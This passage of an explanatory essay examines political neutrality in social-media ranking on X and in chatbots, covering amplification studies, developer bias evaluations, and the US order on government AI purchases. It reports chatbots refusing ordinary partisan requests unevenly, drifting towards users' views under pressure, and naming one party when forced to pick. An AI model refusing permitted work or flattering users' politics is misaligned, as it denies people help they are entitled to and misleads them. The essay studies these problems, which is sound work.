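| Bus plan | 10% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Insult | 4% | 3% | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The insult ranks first if replies have a weight of 5, and the bus plan ranks first if they have a weight of 1. The order changes at 1.5. The formula doesn't use either politician's party, but if one party's politicians write more posts that people argue with, a higher weight on replies will give that party more reach.

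Negative weights can also change the ranking. If the model also predicts a 1 in 2,000 chance that this viewer will report the insult, the insult's score falls by 234 × 0.0005 = 0.117, from 0.17 to 0.053, and the bus plan comes first again. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* rejects the popular claim that one report cancels out 468 likes, because the weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of what other people did.

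In January 2026 X's documentation stated that the company had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. But people still choose and change the weights. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports that in documentation from 2023, a reply had the same weight as 27 reposts. A reply now has the same weight as five reposts. The published code also only partly explains what people see. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* points out that a model's behaviour depends much more on its training data than on its code, because the data contain the patterns of user behaviour that the model learns.

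### Which parties Twitter amplified

When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a random sample of users who had the ranked feed. The study covered tweets from 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Several of the researchers worked for Twitter.

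Amplification measures how much more likely a user with the ranked feed was to see at least one of a party's tweets than a user without it. An amplification of 0% means the party's tweets reached the same share of users in both groups, and 100% means they reached twice the share in the ranked group.

In the US, Japan, the UK, France, Spain and Canada, the largest mainstream party of the right received significantly more amplification than the largest mainstream party of the left. The difference was greatest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the UK, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Germany showed no significant difference. Being in government doesn't explain the pattern, since the Canadian Conservatives were in opposition. Parties of the far left and far right generally received less amplification than moderate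 ones.

Individual politicians' amplification, however, was not significantly related to their party. Both findings can be true because a party's amplification also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose a party has two politicians who each reach 100 people in the chronological feed, with no overlap, so the party reaches 200. Ranking then doubles each politician's audience to 200. If both now reach the same 200 people, the party's audience is still 200 and its amplification is 0%. If they reach different people, the party's audience is 400 and its amplification is 100%.

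The study probably understates the effect of ranking, because people with the chronological feed also saw tweets that users of the ranked feed had shared. Huszár and colleagues don't explain why the right gained more, though they suggest that parties may use Twitter differently. The results are for the algorithm Twitter used in 2020, before Musk bought the company.

### Hostile posts and what users say they want

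A platform could defend an uneven result by arguing that it gives people what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this argument in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed, then mixed the two sets and asked the person to rate every tweet.

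The table shows how ratings of the ranked tweets differed from ratings of the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the ratings vary.

| What users rated | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | – | +0.24 |
| How they felt about the other side afterwards | – | −0.17 |
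| Whether they wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Ranking by engagement can therefore increase the time people spend on a platform while showing them political posts they want less.

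The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study captured their feeds at a single moment. It also predates X's current ranking model.

A newer study of 715 X users found a similar mismatch. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how researchers compared each user's two feeds with their answers to a questionnaire about their values. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to gain prominence in the ranked feed than posts that matched them. The researchers' explanation is that people often engage with posts because they disagree with them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Democrats saw more "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger), though it is unclear why.

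Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that the finding was out of date. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reports that Bier agreed predicted replies had been the largest cause of ragebait, but said that X had since given them more weight on friends' posts and that ragebait had fallen sharply. In the published code, the weight on a reply rises from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. If the bus plan came from such a friend and the insult did not, the bus plan would score 0.25 and beat the insult's 0.17. But if the insult came from a friend too, it would score 0.62, because the higher weight applies to friendly and angry replies alike.

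### X's feed and political opinions

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ranked feed changes what people think. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and paid them to stay on the assigned feed. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before the experiment. The table compares people who switched with people who kept their original feed.

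| Outcome | Switching to the ranked feed | Switching to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
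| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. People who switched to the ranked feed became slightly more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an overall index of political attitudes. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

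The researchers suggest that switching back had no effect because the ranked feed had already changed whom people followed. People who moved to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. But people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also have been easier to influence. That group had only 1,206 people, and most participants' compliance with their assigned feed was self-reported. The effects seem concentrated among Republicans and independents.

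Whether the ranked feed favoured conservatives depends on what it is compared with. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%, so ranking helped conservatives more. But liberal posts were still nearly twice as common as conservative ones in the ranked feed. If a neutral feed is one with equal shares, both feeds favoured liberals.

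The experiment took place before Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024 and before X rebuilt its ranking around a newer model. It is good evidence that a ranked feed can shift opinions, but not that X's current feed shifts them in the same direction.

### Whether a chronological feed is neutral

All these studies use a chronological feed as the baseline. Its order doesn't depend on what a post is about or how people will react to it, but it gives more space to accounts that post often. If someone follows ten accounts that post once a day and one that posts 30 times, the frequent poster's posts make up three quarters of the feed. X's ranking limits this by reducing the scores of further posts from the same author. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and later ones keep less, but never below 25%.

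In Gauthier and colleagues' data, news outlets accounted for 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the ranked one. Newspapers could reasonably complain that ranking hides their posts, though people who post once a week might object to being crowded out by newspapers in a chronological feed.

The ranked feed also affects the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues found that after people switched to the ranked feed, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not switched. Milli and colleagues note that users may learn to write the kind of post that ranking rewards, which then appears in chronological feeds too. The chronological feed is still a useful comparison, but it doesn't show what people would see if the ranking algorithm had never existed.

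Turning ranking off can also reduce how much people use a platform. Gauthier and colleagues describe an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in which a chronological feed lowered engagement but had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation. In their own experiment, switching to the ranked feed raised an index of self-reported engagement by 0.14 SD, while switching away from it lowered the index by 0.06 SD, a change that was not statistically significant. Turning ranking off may therefore reduce engagement less among people who already follow accounts they found through the ranked feed.

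### Ranking posts by something else

Platforms could rank posts by something other than engagement. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and selecting the ten that the person most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and hostile than Twitter's, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

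People could only answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked if they wanted to see similar tweets, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, instead of at random, readers saw much less hostile content and no more content from their own side. This change did not lower stated satisfaction, because it only swapped tweets with equal ratings. It resembles choosing the more neutral of two equally accurate classifiers. But the simulation can't show how much less time people would spend on such a feed, and a platform would choose from far more than twenty tweets.

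Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic views up or down in X's ranked feed. This changed how people felt about the opposing party, whereas switching between X's own two feeds had not.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that lets users set the weight of each of a set of basic human values and ranks posts by how strongly they express those values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users created feeds that reflected their values and differed substantially from engagement-based ones. With this system, the company does not have to choose one set of values for everyone, but Stanford HAI reports that its researchers worry that a similar tool could produce feeds that merely echo users' tastes. The company would also bear any loss from users spending less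 time on the platform.

### Equal treatment by a formula

American courts have considered whether a recommendation system is neutral if it treats all content alike. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of Nohemi Gonzalez, a student whom Islamic State attackers killed in Paris in 2015, sued Google because its video site, YouTube, had recommended the group's videos. Google relied on Section 230, a law that generally prevents courts from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post. Google's defenders argued that YouTube used the same method to recommend Islamic State videos and cooking videos, showing each to people likely to watch it.

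The Supreme Court sent the case back in May 2023 without deciding how Section 230 applies to recommendations. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a related case it decided the same day, the Court described the platforms' algorithms as indifferent to the nature of the content. It ruled that the claims did not show that the companies had knowingly helped terrorists carry out an attack.

Equal treatment helps answer that accusation, because knowingly helping someone involves more than running a system that they happen to benefit from. It is weaker support for a claim of political neutrality, because X's formula treats the bus plan and the insult alike, but the weight it gives to replies determines which politician gains. In Patten's terms, a system can be neutral in treatment but not in effect.

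Even equal treatment of accounts needs checking. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared real users' feeds on Twitter before it became X and found that Elon Musk's posts received disproportionately more exposure in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. This doesn't prove that anyone gave him special treatment, since a formula that rewards engagement may favour an account that attracts a lot of it. The study also found that paying for verification made no difference to an account's visibility.

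No ranking can give every party the same reach, so an unequal effect alone doesn't show that a company has done something wrong. A more useful test, which Phillips-Brown proposed for search engines, is whether the company could have avoided the disadvantage without serving its aim less well. If the aim is to show people what they want, Milli and colleagues' results suggest that Twitter could have shown fewer hostile political posts and served that aim better. If the aim is to keep people on the platform, the company can reply that they would spend less time there if it showed fewer hostile posts, but then it can't defend the ranking as simply what users asked for.

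## Chatbots that are asked to be politically neutral

A chatbot writes its own answers, rather than arranging other people's posts as a social media feed does, so it can favour a political side through the facts it picks, the arguments it leaves out, or its tone. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, touched on politics on the day of the US midterm elections. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races and ballot measures.

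Developers say they want chatbots to be politically neutral. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins, "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." But developers also train chatbots to be truthful, safe and pleasing to users, and any of these aims can conflict with neutrality.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no answer to a political question can meet this definition, because moderation is itself a political position and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. In their view, even the ideal of neutrality favours tolerance and civility over views that reject them.

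They also doubt that anyone could verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and nobody can fully discern a decision maker's intent. Neutrality is also technically difficult because chatbots learn from text and ratings by people who have political views, and because a chatbot's answers vary at random. A chatbot that endorsed each of two candidates half the time would be neutral on average, but every user would get a one-sided answer.

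Although the points about moderation and silence show that a chatbot can't be neutral in effect, it could still be neutral in justification, meaning that the reasons for its policy don't assume one side is better. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to set out the main arguments about abortion because the developer thinks users should decide for themselves. This may help whichever side's arguments sound better in summary, but the developer's reason doesn't depend on either side being right.

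Fisher and colleagues concede more than their title suggests. They accept that neutrality of justification may be possible if people accept that it rests on values such as tolerance. Someone who rejects tolerance will consider a policy justified this way biased, but most Republicans and Democrats could accept the reason for it, and American developers mainly promise to be neutral between those two groups. Such a policy is locally neutral, in Phillips-Brown's sense, but not globally neutral.

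The difficulty of discerning intent also matters less for a chatbot than for a politician, because researchers can send a chatbot the same request from opposite political sides thousands of times and compare the answers. This can reveal unequal treatment, but not why the developer chose its policy.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues want developers to approximate neutrality instead, and they propose eight techniques. In their notation, x is the user's request and M(x) is the chatbot's answer. They illustrate avoidance with the question of what percentage of the overall budget should go to education from kindergarten to the end of high school. The avoidance answer below is theirs, and the other answers are invented. The last column lists the qualities they think each technique lacks, out of usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control.

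| Technique | Formal definition | Possible answer to the budget question | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | "I can't answer that." | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | dist(M(x), {y*}) > k | These schools serve students aged 5 to 18. | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | The arguments for spending more, less or the same | Safety, clarity |
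| Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | "40%, but this reflects a left-leaning view of public spending." | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L) | The same answer in liberal and conservative states | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Every user Uⱼ gets Mⱼ | A higher figure for users who favour public spending | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | Mᵢ with B(i) | 40%, from a chatbot whose developer publishes its political leanings | Safety, fairness |
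| Neutrality through diversity | Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k | Different figures from different companies' chatbots | Safety, clarity |

In the definition of avoidance, y* is a direct answer, dist measures how different two answers are in meaning, and k is a threshold that somebody has to choose. For pluralism, y₁ to yₘ are all the reasonable viewpoints. The term b(i) describes the bias of an answer, and B(i) describes the bias of a whole chatbot. K and L are sets of background facts about either the user or the topic. A user Uⱼ has political bias j, and Mⱼ is a chatbot with the same bias. Var measures how much the answers of n chatbots vary.

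Each technique has drawbacks that the ratings don't fully reflect. Refusal frustrates users, and it could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Even an evasive answer can influence users. If the chatbot says that schools currently receive 30% of the budget, some may take this as an endorsement of 30%. Pluralism makes answers long and requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable. An answer labelled as biased can still do harm. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased chatbots influence even users who know about the bias.

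Uniform neutrality does best in the table, but it can be very weak. If K and L describe only the user, a chatbot that told everyone to vote for the same party would satisfy it. It is stricter if K and L describe the topic, because the chatbot must then discuss Donald Trump and Barack Obama with similar warmth. Uniform neutrality also contradicts reflective neutrality, which requires different answers for different users. Developers therefore can't get closer to neutrality by combining all eight techniques and have to decide which kind they want.

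The definition of diversity has a similar gap. Suppose a left-wing answer scores −1 and a right-wing answer scores +1. If nine of ten chatbots give the left-wing answer, the variance is 0.36, so this market would count as diverse with a threshold of 0.3.

### Training a chatbot to be even-handed

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a mixture of pluralism and uniform neutrality. By default, Claude should not volunteer political opinions and should present several perspectives where experts or the public lack an empirical or moral consensus. If a user asks for the best case for a view, Claude should usually provide one that the view's supporters would recognise as their own.

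Anthropic trains Claude to be politically neutral partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that come closer to a list of written traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the chatbot as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also puts similar guidance in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation in the company's app. Businesses that build their own products on Claude can configure it to express their views instead.

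The aims partly conflict. Another trait is that Claude should not produce rhetoric that could "unduly" alter people's political views, but a persuasive essay is meant to alter views. A chatbot that refused all such essays would treat both sides alike but be much less useful.

### Measuring even-handedness with paired prompts

To test the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. Both requests in a pair concern the same topic, but they come from opposing political sides. For example, one might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and the other for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. A grading model then judged the answers on three measures:

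- Even-handedness is the main measure. The two answers should be similarly helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives is the share of answers that acknowledge counterarguments.
- Refusals is the share of requests that the chatbot declines.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
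| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade itself, another Anthropic model and four competitors' models. To check for favouritism, Anthropic repeated part of the grading with other models. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements and with Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other on only 85%.

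These figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs passed. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement also can't reveal blind spots that the graders share. Still, a Claude model acting as grader ranked two rivals above both Claude models, which is some evidence against crude favouritism.

Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most when grading Llama 4. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one only said that the issue was complex. Claude failed such pairs because only one side had received real help. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how much substance the grader required.

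The comparison between companies isn't quite fair, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it had found that these prompts can make a noticeable difference. The requests are also mainly about American politics, and each conversation ends after one answer.

Newer Claude models score slightly higher. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* gave Opus 4.7 95% and Sonnet 4.6 96%. Anthropic's three 5.5 models scored 99% in October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, also ran its own test of 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, with graders from other companies. They judged Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate could be as low as 82%,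 so the test supports a high score but doesn't confirm 99%.

OpenAI's evaluation of political bias covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a personal opinion, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. The worst-case scores of the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. Overall, the GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than their predecessors'. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

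A chatbot that wrote equally fiery replies to angry liberals and angry conservatives could do well on Anthropic's test but would lose points for both replies on OpenAI's. This is one reason GPT-5 could look good in OpenAI's results and mediocre in Anthropic's.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. If 5% of answers were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 0.2% of the political ones.

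### Making a chatbot choose

A chatbot that helps both sides equally may still favor one when made to choose. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. Each model usually picked the same party even in districts that heavily favored the other. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

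OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The test also ruled out refusal and pluralism, the answers a neutral chatbot would normally give. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations, in a one-week sample before the election. But users ask more often about obscure contests, where they probably know little that could counteract a chatbot's lean.

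Other researchers have given chatbots political quizzes, such as the Political Compass, which places people on economic and social scales. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used two quizzes and acknowledged that they oversimplify people's views and can't capture long conversations. A score at the centre of a quiz isn't necessarily neutral, for the reason Fisher and colleagues give about moderate views.

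Answers also depend on the wording of the request. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes a project that put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily from July 2024. The researchers found that the models were "sensitive to steering" and that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time.

### The Washington Post's test

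In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six leading models about political controversies and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and one contained only right-leaning arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

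The newspaper had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, which leaves little room to present a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that removed the restrictions one after another. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
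|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's instructions | About 80% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe, and was excluded, unless at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One excluded question asked whether the US should conquer territory for its resources. Most Republicans would also say no, so a chatbot answering no isn't evidence of left-wing bias.

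In the replication, however, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers on the remaining questions showed at least a slight preference for the left under stricter scoring, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. A chatbot can mention both sides and still make one sound better. The graders for this part were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, again made by the companies being tested, though the essay's author also checked samples by hand.

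Current models can look neutral or partisan depending on the test. The best ones give nearly equal help with opposing requests, but some still lean left when they discuss an issue freely. Grok and GPT chose opposite parties when Convovo made them pick one.

### Training for truth

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether training for truthfulness could itself produce a left-wing lean. They studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, so any political lean in the scores can pass into the chatbot.

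The researchers trained Pythia language models of three sizes as reward models, using four collections of true and false statements that included science questions, facts from Wikipedia and obvious facts about the world. The models from all 12 combinations of size and data should have rewarded truth. The researchers then used them to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic.

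In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The lean usually grew with model size. It was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxes the right-leaning statements scored higher. Three existing reward models trained on human preferences instead of facts also leaned left.

The researchers found political content in only about 2% of one collection of training data and less than 1% of the others, and the lean appeared even after they removed that content. Writing style could also cause a lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing the word. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that used only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean for one collection, the facts written by other AI models,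 but not for the other three.

The cause could also be what the models had learned before this training, or the political statements themselves. GPT-3.5 wrote all the pairs, and it may have made the left-leaning statements sound more like facts. The study therefore doesn't show that the left is correct more often. Many political statements express values that facts can't confirm, and the training data contained almost nothing about the issues in dispute.

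The study also doesn't show that today's chatbots must lean further left because they are larger. Its largest reward model, one of the three existing ones, had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest one trained for the study had 6.9 billion. Both are small by current standards, and developers now train specifically for even-handedness. The LessWrong essay suggests that more capable models are better at detecting and correcting their own leanings. Claude's high scores on paired prompts are consistent with this, although those scores measure whether it helps both sides equally, not which text a reward model rates higher.

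### False balance

Truth and neutrality can also conflict more directly. On some disputes the evidence favours one party's position, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that an accurate model can then appear biased. A developer could make the chatbot appear neutral by having it present both positions as equally credible. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism", also known as false balance. It misleads users about the evidence even if every sentence in the answer is true.

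Most political questions mix facts with values, so a chatbot can often avoid false balance by separating them. For example, the factual question of whether human activity is warming the climate has a well-supported answer. Whether a government should tax carbon also depends on how people weigh present costs against future harm, so the chatbot can set out several views without misrepresenting anything. In its guidelines, Anthropic allows for this distinction by asking for several perspectives only where consensus is lacking.

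Its main measure handles the distinction less well. For example, one request might ask for research showing that humans cause climate change, and the paired request for research showing that they don't. A high score requires similarly strong evidence in both answers, but an honest chatbot would give much stronger evidence in the first. On such a topic, a perfect score could indicate false balance, so whether 99% is better than 95% depends on how many of the 150 topics have lopsided evidence.

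Too much caution can also create false balance on moral questions. Presenting competing perspectives suits a debate about tax rates, but it can be the wrong response to a question about basic rights. Fisher and colleagues asked ten models for their opinions on principles from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the researchers thought needed no balancing. GPT-4o answered 65% of the questions directly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 8% directly and presented competing perspectives on 69%. Both models are from 2024, and Claude's developer has since changed how it trains for neutrality.

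### When users prefer agreement

Companies often train chatbots on users' ratings, and Fisher and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views. A chatbot trained this way will tend towards reflective neutrality, even if its developer doesn't want that. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users are liberal and 40% are conservative, and they all give a thumbs-up only to answers they agree with. Left-leaning answers would get a thumbs-up from 60% of users and right-leaning answers from 40%, while balanced answers might get none. Answers that matched each user's views would get a thumbs-up from everyone.

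Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-wing lean in popular models. The researchers could prompt many of the models to take a more neutral stance, and more users trusted the result. People may enjoy agreement in a single conversation but want a chatbot they can trust in general. If so, a company that optimises for ratings of single answers would underestimate how much its users value neutrality.

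Long conversations make the problem worse. In a benchmark from the company Vetto, simulated users of nine political types argue with a chatbot. The most common finding is that models drift towards the user's position under sustained pressure. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the scenarios at the first attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 57%, GPT-5.5 passed 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 30%. Gemini came last here, although it was the most balanced model in the Washington Post's test of short answers. Anthropic's paired prompts and the Post's questions could not have detected this drift, because both tests stop after one answer.

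OpenAI tries to satisfy users' preferences without adopting their politics. According to OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design*, people can adjust ChatGPT's tone and how it presents information, but these settings don't change the facts. Presentation and facts are hard to separate in politics, where a chatbot can support either side by choosing which true facts to mention.

### Refusals that fall unevenly

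Chatbots also refuse some requests for safety reasons, and these refusals can favour one side even if each looks reasonable on its own. Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports that in April 2023 ChatGPT would write a poem about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. By early May it would write one about Trump as well.

Chatbots can still treat the parties differently. The Stochastic Parrot asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to write an email to a neighbour on behalf of each party, ten times per party. The model refused the Republican email seven times and the Democratic one once. If it were equally likely to refuse both, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in 50. But the test covered only one task, so it doesn't show that the model refuses Republicans in general.

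The LessWrong essay suggests that training models hard to avoid bigotry may also teach them to avoid ordinary Republican material, because the bigotry they can most easily recognise online comes mostly from the far right and often appears alongside that material. This explanation is plausible, but the essay doesn't test it.

If the explanation is right, developers face a version of the problem with risk scores. For example, a chatbot might receive 1,000 legitimate requests for arguments in favour of more immigration and 1,000 for arguments in favour of less. A safety filter that refuses any request that looks too much like hate speech might wrongly refuse 20 of the first kind and 60 of the second. The filter would be applying the same threshold to every request, but its false positive rates would be 2% and 6%.

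The developer has the same choices as a court. It could raise the threshold and let more real hate speech through, use a separate threshold for each side, or try to build a better filter. It could also equalise the rates by refusing another 40 requests from the favoured side, but this levelling down would leave the side that complained no better off.

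## The US rule that government chatbots be truthful and neutral

Companies decide how neutral to make the chatbots they offer the public, but since 2025 the US government has set terms for the ones it buys. It did so partly because Google's Gemini chatbot, which gained an image generator in February 2024, gave users pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers.

### What went wrong with Gemini's pictures

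Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to vary the people it drew. Raghavan (2024) gives the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. A user who asks for football players or someone walking a dog probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity. But Google had not allowed for requests where variety was wrong, such as those about particular periods of history. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Gizmodo (2024) mentions the model's apparent refusal to draw white people.

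Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launch. By then, critics including Elon Musk were calling the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*).

Phillips-Brown's distinction between supplementing an aim and overriding it applies here. A request for a picture of someone walking a dog leaves ethnicity open, so Google's preference for variety only supplemented the request. The same preference overrode accuracy when the request was for a German soldier of 1943, which leaves much less open.

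### The two principles

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It directs federal agencies to buy large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, only if their developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

- Truth-seeking: the model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
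- Ideological neutrality: the model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

The order's first example is a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. The order doesn't name the model, but the description matches Google's Gemini. Trump blames training that put DEI ahead of accuracy, whereas Raghavan says Google wanted varied pictures but never inaccurate ones.

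The ban on built-in judgements concerns intent, so in Patten's terms it is a test of aim. A developer would not breach it if their model came to lean left by accident, as some reward models trained only on true and false statements did. The requirement that the model actually be neutral is broader and could also cover an accidental lean.

The exception narrows the ban further, because vendors may comply by disclosing their ideological judgements, for example by sharing the system prompt or evaluation results. A chatbot with an openly declared slant might therefore comply with the ban, though it would hardly be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool.

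### What vendors must disclose

On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), gave agencies instructions for carrying out the order. His memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), covers every LLM that an agency buys, including those inside other software. It doesn't cover AI that a contractor chooses to use for its own paperwork, or national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where they can. Agencies need not apply it to free open-source models, but should check them before use.

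Agencies must ask every vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. If that isn't enough, an agency can ask for more, including:

- what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy
- the system prompt, especially any instructions about disputed or incomplete information
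- which outputs the safety filters block
- the results and methods of bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts
- any changes made to comply with foreign regulations.

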